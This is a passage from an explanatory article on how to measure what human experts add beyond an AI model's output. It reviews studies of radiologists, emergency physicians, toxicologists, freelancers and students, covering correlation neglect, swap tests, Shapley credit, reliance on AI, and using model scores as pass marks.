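Suppose the AI's accuracy is unchanged and the doctor still flags 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy overall, but the doctor now flags 10% of the healthy people whom the AI wrongly flags. Both then flag 490 sick people and 999 healthy ones, and the chance of disease after two positives falls from 83% to 33%. If the doctor repeats half of the AI's false alarms, the chance falls to 9%. If the doctor copies the AI, it stays at the 6.5% given by the AI's positive alone. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the doctor's conditional value disappears once the doctor repeats more than about 5%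 of the AI's false alarms, because two positives then mean less than an even chance of disease.

Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence, and so counting that evidence twice. In the case with 10% overlap, someone who makes this mistake still believes that two positives mean an 83% chance of disease, so they treat all 1,489 people with two positives. They make 1,509 errors per million, about 50% more than if they had treated nobody.

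Amin and colleagues study this mistake with a model in which a person and an AI each average several clues about an unknown quantity. Say the person has eight clues and the AI has four, three of which the person also has. The overlap, meaning the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, is then 0.75. Amin and colleagues measure how informative something is by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Suppose the person's average and what everyone knew beforehand each have a precision of 1. The AI's average then has a precision of 0.5.

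Alone, the person has an expected squared error of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Someone who combined the two averages perfectly would reduce it slightly, to 0.49. For someone who treats them as independent, the expected error is

1/T + 2 × overlap × (AI's precision) / T²

where T is the sum of the three precisions, here 2.5. This gives 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52, so the person does worse with the AI than without it. The 0.40 is the error they would have if the averages really were independent, and the 0.12 is the penalty for the overlap.

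In this model, AI always helps a person who neglects correlation if the overlap is below one half. Above one half, it does harm unless it is strong enough. With an overlap of 0.75, for example, it would need a precision above 1, which is more than the person's own. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) adds that when the AI would do harm, people can do better by trusting it less than its accuracy deserves. This reduces the damage but doesn't correct the double counting.

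Experts seem to make the mistake of treating an AI's predictions as independent of their own information. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. In the model that best fit their behavior, the radiologists made this mistake even though they and the AI drew on the same X-ray. They also gave the AI too little weight overall.

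### A test for expertise

Conditional value is easy to calculate when someone supplies all the probabilities. In practice, an evaluator may have only a file of old cases with the expert's predictions and the outcomes. Alur and colleagues devised a test for whether those predictions contain anything beyond the recorded facts about each case, which statisticians call features. It works as follows:

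1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the expert's two predictions and leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Recompute the expert's loss, such as the number of wrong predictions, on the altered data.
4. Go back to the original data and repeat many times.
5. Count how often the expert does as well on the altered data as on the original, splitting ties at random. That share is, in effect, the p-value.

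A physician sees two patients whose recorded features are the same, admits one who turns out to need treatment, and sends home the other, who turns out not to. If the physician relied only on those features, making the right choice was luck, and across many pairs of patients with matching records, swapping the two decisions should help about as often as it hurts. If swapping nearly always hurts, the physician must have been responding to something that the features leave out.

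Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three US hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient. The recorded features were the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk measure based on blood tests, blood pressure, pulse and a few other facts. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or came back with bleeding in that time. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

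| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The cutoff of 7 is more accurate than the physicians and every other cutoff, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who most needed care. The cutoff of 1 is therefore a fairer comparison. It catches nearly as many of those patients as the physicians do and admits fewer people overall.

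The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched exactly on all nine features. In 956 pairs, swapping the physicians' decisions made no difference, because the two patients had the same outcome or had received the same decision. A swap would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. As in McNemar's test, only these 44 pairs count. If the physicians had no useful information beyond the nine features, a swap in each of these pairs would be equally likely to add or remove errors, and a split of 42 to 2 or better would occur less than once in ten billion tries. The reported p-value was below 0.001, which is about the lowest that 1,000 rounds of swapping can produce.

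The physicians were less accurate than the score, but they had information that no algorithm could get from the score's nine inputs. That information may have included whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score ignores even though they make severe bleeding more likely. However, current AI models can use far more than nine inputs. A model that read the patient's full record and the physician's notes might already have whatever information the physicians were using.

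To test experts against a particular model, an evaluator can pair cases on the model's output instead of its inputs. When Alur and colleagues paired patients by their Glasgow-Blatchford score, swaps added errors in 36 of 1,000 pairs and removed them in 3. Pairing on output is easier when the inputs are long documents or images, because two reports are almost never identical but two risk estimates often are. But it shows only that the expert adds something to that model, since a better model using the same inputs might have captured what the expert added.

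### What the test cannot show

A failure to reject is weak evidence that the expert adds nothing. With only 100 pairs from the same hospital data, the p-value was 0.061, above the usual threshold of 0.05, because only six pairs were informative instead of 44. In simulations where the features were useless for predicting the outcome, the test needed about 1,200 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting an expert who was right 60% of the time. With 200 cases, the expert had to be right about 75% of the time for the test to have the same chance.

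A rejection can also be a false positive if the paired cases aren't similar enough. In another simulation, the expert had no extra information, but the researchers forced all 500 cases into pairs. Many pairs differed on the recorded features, the expert's predictions reflected those differences, and the test wrongly indicated expertise every time. Using fewer, closer pairs avoids this but reduces statistical power.

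Even a sound rejection doesn't show whether the expert had skill or just extra information. An emergency physician might recognize from long experience that a patient looks seriously ill, or might simply have asked about blood thinners. If the question made the difference, the hospital could add it to the form and might no longer need the physician's judgment for that part of the decision. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists made better diagnoses when they could see a patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. When an evaluator pairs cases on the model's output, a rejection could also mean that the expert had the same information as the model and interpreted it better.

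The test also assumes that the expert's prediction doesn't affect the outcome, but admitting a patient can change it. Alur and colleagues think this is a limited problem in their study because a different specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment. In many other settings it would be serious. For example, if a regulator bans every additive a toxicologist calls dangerous, nobody finds out which were safe.

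A low p-value doesn't measure how much the expert's information is worth. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate this in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. They train one algorithm to predict the outcome from the model's output, and another to predict it from both the output and the expert's judgment. They then use each algorithm's predictions to make decisions, and the difference in average payoff estimates how much value the expert's judgment adds to the model's output. In one demonstration, they compared five AI models with radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays, using blood tests for heart problems as the correct answers. Combining the reports with any of the five models gave a higher average payoff than using either alone.

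### Dividing the credit

Another approach is to split the team's score between its members. The usual method is the Shapley value, from game theory. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) describes it in terms of a team that forms one member at a time. Each member's share is the amount by which the score rises when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. With toxicologists at 60, the model at 70 and the team at 75, and a score of 0 for no report at all, there are two orders:

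| Order of joining | Toxicologist adds | Model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicologist, then model | 60 | 15 |
| Model, then toxicologist | 5 | 70 |
| Average | 32.5 | 42.5 |

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total (here, 75), interchangeable members get equal shares, a member who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares from two separate tasks add up to the shares from both together. These are attractive properties for dividing a payment. *Intelligent Machines and Incomplete Information* (2024) uses the same two-way average to divide revenue between two employees, and interprets what each produces alone as their probation period.

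But a regulator deciding whether to keep the toxicologist needs to know their contribution over the model, which is 5 points. The Shapley value is larger because it averages that contribution with what the toxicologist would score without the model. If the toxicologist copies the model and the team scores 70, their contribution over the model is zero, but their Shapley value is still (60 + 0) / 2 = 30.

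The split also depends on the score assigned to having no team. If the scores came from a true-or-false test on which random guessing earns 50, it would be reasonable to divide only the 25 points above 50. The toxicologist's share would then be (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5 and the model's 17.5, but the toxicologist's contribution over the model would still be 5.

The choice of method also matters in teams made up only of AI agents. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compared an approximate Shapley value with a simpler measure, the full team's result minus its result without a given agent. The simpler measure better identified the decisive steps. The Shapley value tended to give credit for steady but routine behavior, such as combining other agents' comments coherently.

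### Getting the value out

Conditional value describes what an ideal decision maker could do with the expert's judgment. That decision maker would have to know how often the expert and the model are right, how often they make the same mistakes, and in which kinds of cases. Few organizations know any of this, so a skeptic can fairly reply that conditional value is a weak defense of experts if nobody has a workable way to obtain it.

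Showing people the model's output may not be enough. Guo and colleagues analyzed an experiment on detecting fake videos and found that the AI's predictions held about 65% of the value of all the information available, while people's unaided judgments held about 15%. Judgments people made after seeing the AI's predictions held only about 30%.

A fixed formula for combining the two opinions is also risky. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that an additive is harmful and a toxicologist gives 40%, and both are well calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that any fixed rule for turning such pairs of probabilities into a yes or no will sometimes be less accurate than the worse of the two forecasters, unless it almost always follows the same one. Combining the forecasts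 safely requires knowing something about how their errors relate, which usually means collecting data on both.

Some methods work if there is enough data. One, from *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), sorts cases into groups within which no algorithm of a chosen type can usefully tell one case from another. It then uses past outcomes to estimate how much weight to give the expert's opinion in each group. Suppose half of the patients in one group have a collapsed lung. An algorithm can do no better than give every patient in the group a 50% chance, for an average squared error of 0.25. If a physician is right about three quarters of the group, the method predicts 75% when the physician says yes and 25% when the physician says no, and the error drops to about 0.19. If the physician's opinion is uninformative in another group, the method gives it no weight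 there. In an X-ray task, the groups where human judgment could improve on the algorithms held nearly 30% of patients, and a hospital could identify these patients in advance.

A hospital could then reserve radiologists' time for the cases where they help most. Shah and colleagues simulated this by letting a radiologist review one image in ten. They counted a decision as correct if it agreed with the majority of four other radiologists. Sending the radiologist the images where they were expected to improve the decision most led to 8.8 more correct decisions per 100 images than using the AI alone. Sending those where they were expected to add the most information led to a gain of only 4.6. A much simpler policy, sending the images on which the AI was closest to undecided, led to a gain of 7.4, so most of the benefit did not require estimating anything about the radiologist.

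All of these methods need many past cases with the expert's opinion, the model's output and a known outcome. Hospitals have these for X-rays, but a food regulator might have only a few dozen toxicology reports and no way of knowing for years which additives were harmful. Even if its toxicologists had large conditional value, the regulator could not measure it or build a rule to use it. For that regulator, the 5 points by which the team beat the model are a better guide than what an ideal decision maker could have achieved.

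## What experiments on people working with AI have found

The regulator in the running example has scores for toxicologists alone, the model alone, and both together. Many well-known experiments on people and AI report only two of these three scores, which limits what we can conclude from them.

### Experiments with an arm missing

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In one-day workshops in mid-2024, they developed ideas for new products, packaging or marketing. Each person was randomly assigned to work alone or in a pair, with or without an AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Expert judges graded the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

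Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. Individuals with AI also took 16% less time. AI therefore raised scores by 0.37 standard deviations for individuals and 0.15 for pairs, and it helped a person working alone at least as much as adding a human colleague did.

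The experiment can't show what the professionals added to the AI, because nobody reported a grade for the AI's own proposals. The researchers generated such proposals by repeatedly giving GPT-4o the instructions with no further help, but used them only to compare wording. The AI's proposals closely resembled each other, while proposals by people using AI were more varied. This suggests that people changed what the AI gave them, but it doesn't show that they improved it. The published results are consistent with the AI's own proposals scoring 0.30 on the same scale, which would put individuals' contribution over the model at 0.07, but also with a score of 0.50, which would put it at −0.13.

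The amount of AI text people kept doesn't by itself show how much they contributed. Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences. Although this looks like copying, those who submitted only AI-written sentences had sent the assistant 24 prompts on average, so they had probably done more than paste in the brief.

The missing grade also matters for the paper's findings about expertise. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference disappeared with AI. Employees who rarely worked on new products also did about as well with AI as pairs that included someone who did so regularly. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can spread expertise through a company. But the same pattern would appear if the AI wrote most of each proposal, whoever was using it.

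Microsoft's study of medical diagnosis tested a model alone but apparently did not test physicians working with it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives scores for the system and for physicians, but none for the two working together. On 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 22% of the time without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

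The system alone made far more correct diagnoses than these physicians did alone. The physicians' contribution over the model was −47 points on the hard cases and −33 on the emergency cases. These scores don't measure how physicians would do with the system's help. If they could solve a third of the hard cases that MAI-DxO gets wrong, and always knew when to overrule it, the pair would reach about 89%. If they often overruled it when it was right, the pair would score below 83%.

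The human-only arm also needs checking. In the first version of the study, from 2025, the system scored 85% and 21 American and British physicians scored 19.9%. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, those physicians could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. Since physicians normally have such resources, the later figure of 36% is a fairer baseline. But those physicians were still generalists, and 박 cites TechCrunch's objection that hospitals usually give such hard cases to specialists or teams. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that could show what happens when physicians use the system.

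In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 on its own easily outscored both the physicians who used it and those who didn't. Without that third arm, GPT-4 would have looked almost useless, because physicians scored only 2 points higher with it than without it.

### The average of 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments that reported all three scores. Of 5,126 papers, they kept 74, which contained 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments tested several conditions, giving 370 results in total.

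Results from different tasks were combined using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. If toxicologists' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 would mean a difference of 5 points.

| Measure | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift, all experiments | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
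| Synergy where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Synergy in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people did considerably better with AI than without it, but human-AI teams did somewhat worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams did better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

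The AI helped people more when it was better alone than when they were. When people are better alone, synergy is the same as uplift, so the AI added 0.46 to their performance. When the AI is better alone, synergy is the same as contribution over the model, so the −0.54 means that people working with the AI scored 0.54 below the AI alone. Uplift in those experiments was 0.74, which is above the overall average. The AI's lead over people equals uplift minus contribution over the model, so it must have been roughly 0.74 + 0.54 = 1.28. Working with the AI moved people a little more than halfway from their own score to the AI's.

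The averages poorly predict how any particular team will perform. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation in synergy reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. They also found no significant effect on synergy from the type of participant or from two heavily studied features, showing people the AI's confidence and showing them an explanation of its answer.

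Results differed between decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and creation tasks, in which they produced something open-ended, such as text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks leave more room for dividing the work, because a person can supply the idea and the AI can fill in routine parts. The average gain for creation tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

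About 85% of the results in the meta-analysis came from decision tasks, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so it mainly covers people deciding whether to accept an AI's suggestion. It is also old. Very few of the experiments could have used a model as capable as GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, three months before the search period ended. The results are better evidence about how people handle advice than about how a team using a current model would score.

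### Trusting the model too much or too little

Reliance is how much a person follows the model's output, whether that output is right or wrong. Over-reliance means accepting the model's wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting its right ones. Both lower the team's score, and a person can do both on the same task.

Suppose a toxicologist and a model each judge whether 100 additives are safe. Both are right about 45 and both are wrong about 15. The model alone is right about another 25, and the toxicologist alone is right about the remaining 15, so the model scores 70 and the toxicologist 60. If the final decision is the toxicologist's, the team's score depends on how the toxicologist resolves the 40 disagreements.

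| What the toxicologist does when they disagree | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 60 |
| Always follows the model | 70 |
| Follows the model in 15 of the 25 cases where it is right and 6 of the 15 where it is wrong | 69 |
| Follows the model in 21 of the 25 cases where it is right and 6 of the 15 where it is wrong | 75 |
| Always picks the right answer | 85 |

In the third row, the toxicologist has some ability to tell when the model is wrong, and follows it 60% of the time when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. The team still scores lower than the model alone, because it loses 10 correct decisions to under-reliance and gains only 9 from the toxicologist's corrections. Reducing under-reliance, as in the fourth row, raises the team's score to 75.

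Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that teams do better when people are the stronger partner because such people are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation is that people tend to favor their own opinions, which loses more correct answers when the AI is the stronger partner. In the example above, if the toxicologist followed the model in 40% of the disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, the team would get 45 + 10 + 12 = 67 right, 3 fewer than the model alone. If the scores were swapped, so that the toxicologist got 70 right alone and the model 60, the same habits would give the team 45 + 6 + 20 = 71 right, 1 more than the toxicologist alone.

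The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues favored their own opinions in this way. The AI, an image classifier trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, reported the probability of each condition. It was more accurate than 78% of the 227 radiologists, where accuracy meant how well someone ranked patients by their chance of having a condition. The AI scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. An ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologists' unaided ones would have scored 0.88.

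Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, because gains in some cases roughly canceled out losses in others. The radiologists did pay attention to the predictions, since the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, or when the radiologist had been unsure. They reduced accuracy when the AI was unsure, or when the radiologist had been confident that a condition was absent. For instance, a radiologist who rightly puts the chance of a condition at 5% may raise it to 20% after seeing an AI prediction of 45%.

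Weak incentives and distrust of the AI do not seem to explain the result. Offering some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, and only 16% of those surveyed thought the AI was inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to underweighting the AI and double counting shared evidence, the two errors described in the previous section. They calculate that, unless training can correct these errors, a hospital should usually give a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and only rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction.

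That advice may not apply to newer systems, which can read a patient's history and discuss a case. The study also had no definitive diagnoses to check against. It counted a condition as present if five experienced chest radiologists, on average, thought it more likely than not, so a participant who noticed something those five had missed would have lost credit.

### Learning when to trust the model

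People can learn when to trust an AI only if they find out when it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 studies in the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions with outcome feedback, in which people are told the correct answer after each case. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice.

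Berger and colleagues estimated synergy with and without feedback, on the same scale as Vaccaro and colleagues. The ranges in parentheses are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true average under their statistical model.

| | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Experiments where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

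Feedback made the most difference where the AI explained its answers, plausibly because an explanation can sound convincing whether or not the answer is right. In experiments without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no sign that feedback mattered. Suppose the toxicologist's assistant often justifies its verdicts by comparing an additive with a chemically similar one. After seeing 50 outcomes, the toxicologist might notice that these comparisons are reliable for sweeteners but not for dyes. Without the outcomes, they might find every comparison equally persuasive.

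The evidence that feedback helps is weak. Both intervals in the right-hand column include zero, so teams with feedback may not have outperformed the better partner. The estimate of 0.30 comes from only 24 results. In experiments with explanations, feedback made a difference of 0.60, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.94.

None of the 74 studies randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that were easier to learn. Berger and colleagues checked the factors from the original meta-analysis one at a time, and feedback still looked helpful. But they describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

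Their estimates could also be too low, because most studies reported only average scores for a whole session, including the early cases, before people had learned anything. Berger and colleagues found three studies with data on every case. In those, people came to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, but only when the task gave them useful clues about whom to trust.

Feedback is easiest to give when outcomes are known quickly, as in sales forecasting. A food regulator may wait years for outcomes, but its toxicologists could practice with the assistant on old additives whose effects are now known, as long as the assistant had not learned those effects from its training data.

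### Collaborating or copying

Besides accepting or rejecting a chatbot's suggestions, people can ask it follow-up questions, point out mistakes and break a problem into parts. Riedl and Weidmann studied whether such conversations produce anything beyond copying. Their data cover 396 multiple-choice questions. Each participant answered three alone and then nine more with either GPT-4o or Llama.

They used item response theory, a statistical method that testing companies use to compare people who answered different questions. It gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates the chance of a correct answer as

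1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A person has a 50% chance of answering correctly if their ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance if their ability is one unit higher. Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI, and let each question's difficulty change when AI was available. This model predicted answers better than one with a single ability per person.

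The correlation between people's ability alone and their ability to work with AI was 0.34, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.54. This falls between two extremes. If everyone copied the AI, people using the same model would do about equally well with it, however good they were alone, while if AI just amplified existing skill, the best people alone would also be the best with AI. Three questions are a crude measure of ability alone, however, and among people who had answered six, the correlation was 0.64. Even then, at least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with AI was unrelated to their ability alone.

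The questions the AI could not solve alone provide a more direct test. On these, working with AI raised people's ability relative to question difficulty by about 0.8 units, which would take someone from a 30% chance of answering correctly alone to about 49% with AI. People who did well with AI on the questions it could solve also tended to do well with it on those it couldn't. On questions that both the person and the AI would probably get wrong alone, the pair was right 4.6 percentage points more often than the better of the two alone (interval 0.9 to 8.1).

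GPT-4o outscored Llama by 32 points when the models worked alone, but by only about 6 points when people worked with them. Model-only scores would therefore have greatly overstated how much better a person would do with GPT-4o than with Llama.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to an older experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people judged the sentiment of reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test. They saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation, but could not reply. On average, the teams appeared to show synergy, beating both people alone and the AI alone, but nearly all of the gain came from questions where the AI was right and people followed it. People with the AI did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong.

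When people follow the AI's advice, the team score depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong on the chosen questions. Suppose advice raises accuracy by 20 points on questions the AI gets right and lowers it by 15 on those it gets wrong. If the AI is right on 80% of the questions, accuracy rises by an average of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 15 = 13 points. If it is right on only 40%, accuracy falls by 1 point, even though people respond to the advice in the same way. When Riedl and Weidmann accounted for the choice of questions, they could no longer conclude that teams would beat the better partner on law school questions in general.

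This contrast suggests that conversation helps people do more than copy, but it doesn't prove it, because the two experiments used different people, tasks and AI systems, and neither randomly assigned participants to converse with an AI or just read its advice. An experiment that did this with the same model and questions would provide much stronger evidence.

It is also unclear what people contributed on the questions the AI could not solve. Some may just have found a prompt that let the AI solve them. That is a real contribution, but an evaluator might get the same answers without them by improving elicitation in the model-only baseline. Multiple-choice questions also make it easier for people to benefit from a wrong answer, because an AI can correctly rule out two of four options and still pick the wrong one.

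Riedl and Weidmann note that these tasks represent only a small part of real work. Both models are from 2024, and current models would leave far fewer such questions unsolved.

### The same people in a different workflow

A team's score can change even when the people, the task and the AI stay the same. In the *Barriers to AI Adoption* experiment, 450 freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "dog" and "airplane". They chose an answer, saw the AI's recommendation, and could switch to it. A human resources specialist would score their work, and a higher score improved their chance of another job at double the pay.

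The workers knew that the specialist would be looking for the person likely to be most accurate at the same task with the same AI. The specialist would see only final accuracy for a random third of the workers, but would also see how often the others had switched to the AI's answer.

| | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
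| Share of images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Contribution over the model (AI alone: 85%) | −5.9 | −8.6 |
| Share of workers who beat the AI | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers relied on the AI too little, and being watched made them rely on it even less. In private, when the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer only 64% of the time, although it was far more accurate than they were.

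The workers who were watched had not become more selective about when to follow the AI. The researcher randomly reversed 14% of the switches in the results of workers whose reliance was private. This cut their average gain from the AI from 23.8 points to 20.4, close to the watched workers' gain of 20.3.

The workers had reason to worry about how they looked. When some of them later rated other workers' records, they took off about a third of a point for each percentage point of reliance on the AI and added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy. They marked down reliance even though their own pay depended on picking accurate partners. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good track record did not reduce the effect of being watched.

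Workflows also differ in who does which part of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned some parts of a task to people and others to the AI in advance. The average synergy in those experiments was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether dividing the work helps.

The Procter & Gamble experiment suggests that adding a second person may help produce top proposals, even though pairs with AI had about the same average quality as individuals with AI. About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 6% from people working alone without AI. Individuals with AI were not significantly more likely to produce a top-tenth proposal than individuals without it. A company that wants one excellent idea might therefore prefer pairs, but it might save on salaries by having people work alone with AI if it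 only needs many decent ideas.

The toxicologists' score of 75 with the assistant therefore measures the workflow as well as the toxicologists. Suppose they currently read the assistant's report before forming their own view. The regulator could randomly choose half of the next additives and have the same toxicologists write down their own conclusions first. If the team scored 79 on those additives and the model still scored 70 alone, the toxicologists' contribution over the model would rise from 5 points to 9, with no change in what they know. If the regulator wants to compare two toxicologists, it should have them use the same assistant in the same way, or it may give one of them credit for a better procedure.

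## Model output as a pass mark in teaching and hiring

Once a model can do an assignment or a hiring test well, someone who copies its answer may pass. Some teachers and employers have therefore considered requiring people to do better than the model does alone. They could do this in two ways. With a threshold, the examiner runs the model on the task and fails anyone who does no better. With value-added marking, everyone receives the same model-written draft and earns marks only for improving it.

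Suppose the food regulator examines trainee toxicologists on a report for which the model alone scores 70. If that score is the pass mark, a trainee whose own report scores 60 fails. Under value-added marking, the same trainee starts from the model's report and earns 5 marks by raising it to 75. Subtracting 70 from everyone's score doesn't change the ranking, but starting from a draft might, because trainees then look for mistakes in a finished report instead of writing one, and someone can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

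### A pass mark some students could not reach

*When GenAI resets the assessment baseline* (Jones, 2025) describes an attempt to set such a threshold. Jones, a visiting lecturer at Regent's University London, had students spend 11 weeks in groups developing a start-up company to pitch in a presentation. Jones planned to give the assignment to ChatGPT with its deep research tool on, leave the result unedited, and treat work at that level as a fail or "basic".

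ChatGPT took 20 to 30 minutes to produce a decent business idea, references and a professional script, which Jones fed into two other AI tools to make slides and a video presenter. Jones judged the result better than a lot of the students' work and dropped the plan, because some students would have struggled to pass on their own merit. As undergraduates, they were still learning and weren't expected to get everything right. Jones also thought that such tools had reached the lower end of undergraduate level during that term. Under the planned rule, a group could have failed with work that would have passed a few months earlier.

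The experiment still exposed a problem, since a £20-a-month tool could produce a passable version of an 11-week project. The course allowed students to use AI for help but not to create the work. Jones could often recognize AI-written text but couldn't prove where it came from, and a script that merges six students' writing tends to sound generic anyway.

Jones therefore kept the assignment and looked for other evidence of what the students had done. After each presentation, Jones would ask what had surprised the group most, what interesting discovery they had left out, and how and why their idea had changed. Jones had also seen the groups every week and kept their prototype sketches and business plans. The marking scheme gave credit for logging AI use. A group could still put little effort into the classes and submit an AI-generated project, but its members would probably struggle to answer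 the questions. Jones wrote the article before marking the work, so it doesn't show how well these measures worked.

With hindsight, Jones would have run ChatGPT at the start of term, shown everyone the result, had each group create a full AI project as a starting point, and marked the groups on the value they added.

### Essays marked almost perfect

A threshold would have been even harsher on Estonia's school-leavers. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about whether AI could help grade the country's exam essays, but the researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 20 essays of about 400 words. They gave it the instructions that 12th-grade students had received in a 2024 trial exam, two source texts about free speech and hate speech, and a short guide to good essays based on the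 public marking scheme. GPT-4.1 then graded its own essays, using a prompt that told it not to be lenient.

| Essays | Grader | Average score out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 764 by students | Two people per essay | 13.95 |
| 764 by students | GPT-4.1 | 18.2 |
| 20 by GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 26.95 |

Nineteen of the model's 20 essays got full marks, and the other lost a point for spelling. One human grader gave full marks to only seven student essays and the other to only two, and no essay got full marks from both. If the two graders' marks were averaged, a pass mark set at the model's average of 26.95 out of 27 would have failed all 764 students.

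The fairest comparison in the table is between 26.95 and 18.2, a gap of about 9 points instead of 13, because GPT-4.1 gave both scores. No human graded the model's essays, though, and models often give higher marks to model-written text, so the true gap could be smaller still. Other research on AI marking doesn't show how much smaller. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on research in which AI tools typically gave higher marks than people did. In a study of 761 undergraduate essays, described by the University of Cambridge, three newer models gave middling marks to nearly everything and were least accurate on the best and worst work. GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave its own essays high marks. Human grading would be needed to show whether those essays fitted the marking scheme unusually well or GPT-4.1 overrated its own style.

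Karjus and colleagues argue that the result should not be read as a comparison of ability. The students wrote under time pressure and stress, with little chance to revise, while the researchers had told the model to satisfy each part of the marking scheme. Students could in principle write to the criteria too, since these are public, but may not have absorbed them yet. Some may also not have tried very hard because it was a trial exam. The researchers conclude that the marking scheme rewards features of a text that a model can reliably produce, and that an essay score is weak evidence of what a student has learned.

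They still argue that if a model can reliably outperform the average student, it becomes hard to defend using essay scores from the exam to identify the "best students" or "best schools". Their suggestions resemble what Jones did. Students could explain some of their arguments or choices of sources in a short graded reflection, or defend the essay orally.

### Marks for improving on a frozen baseline

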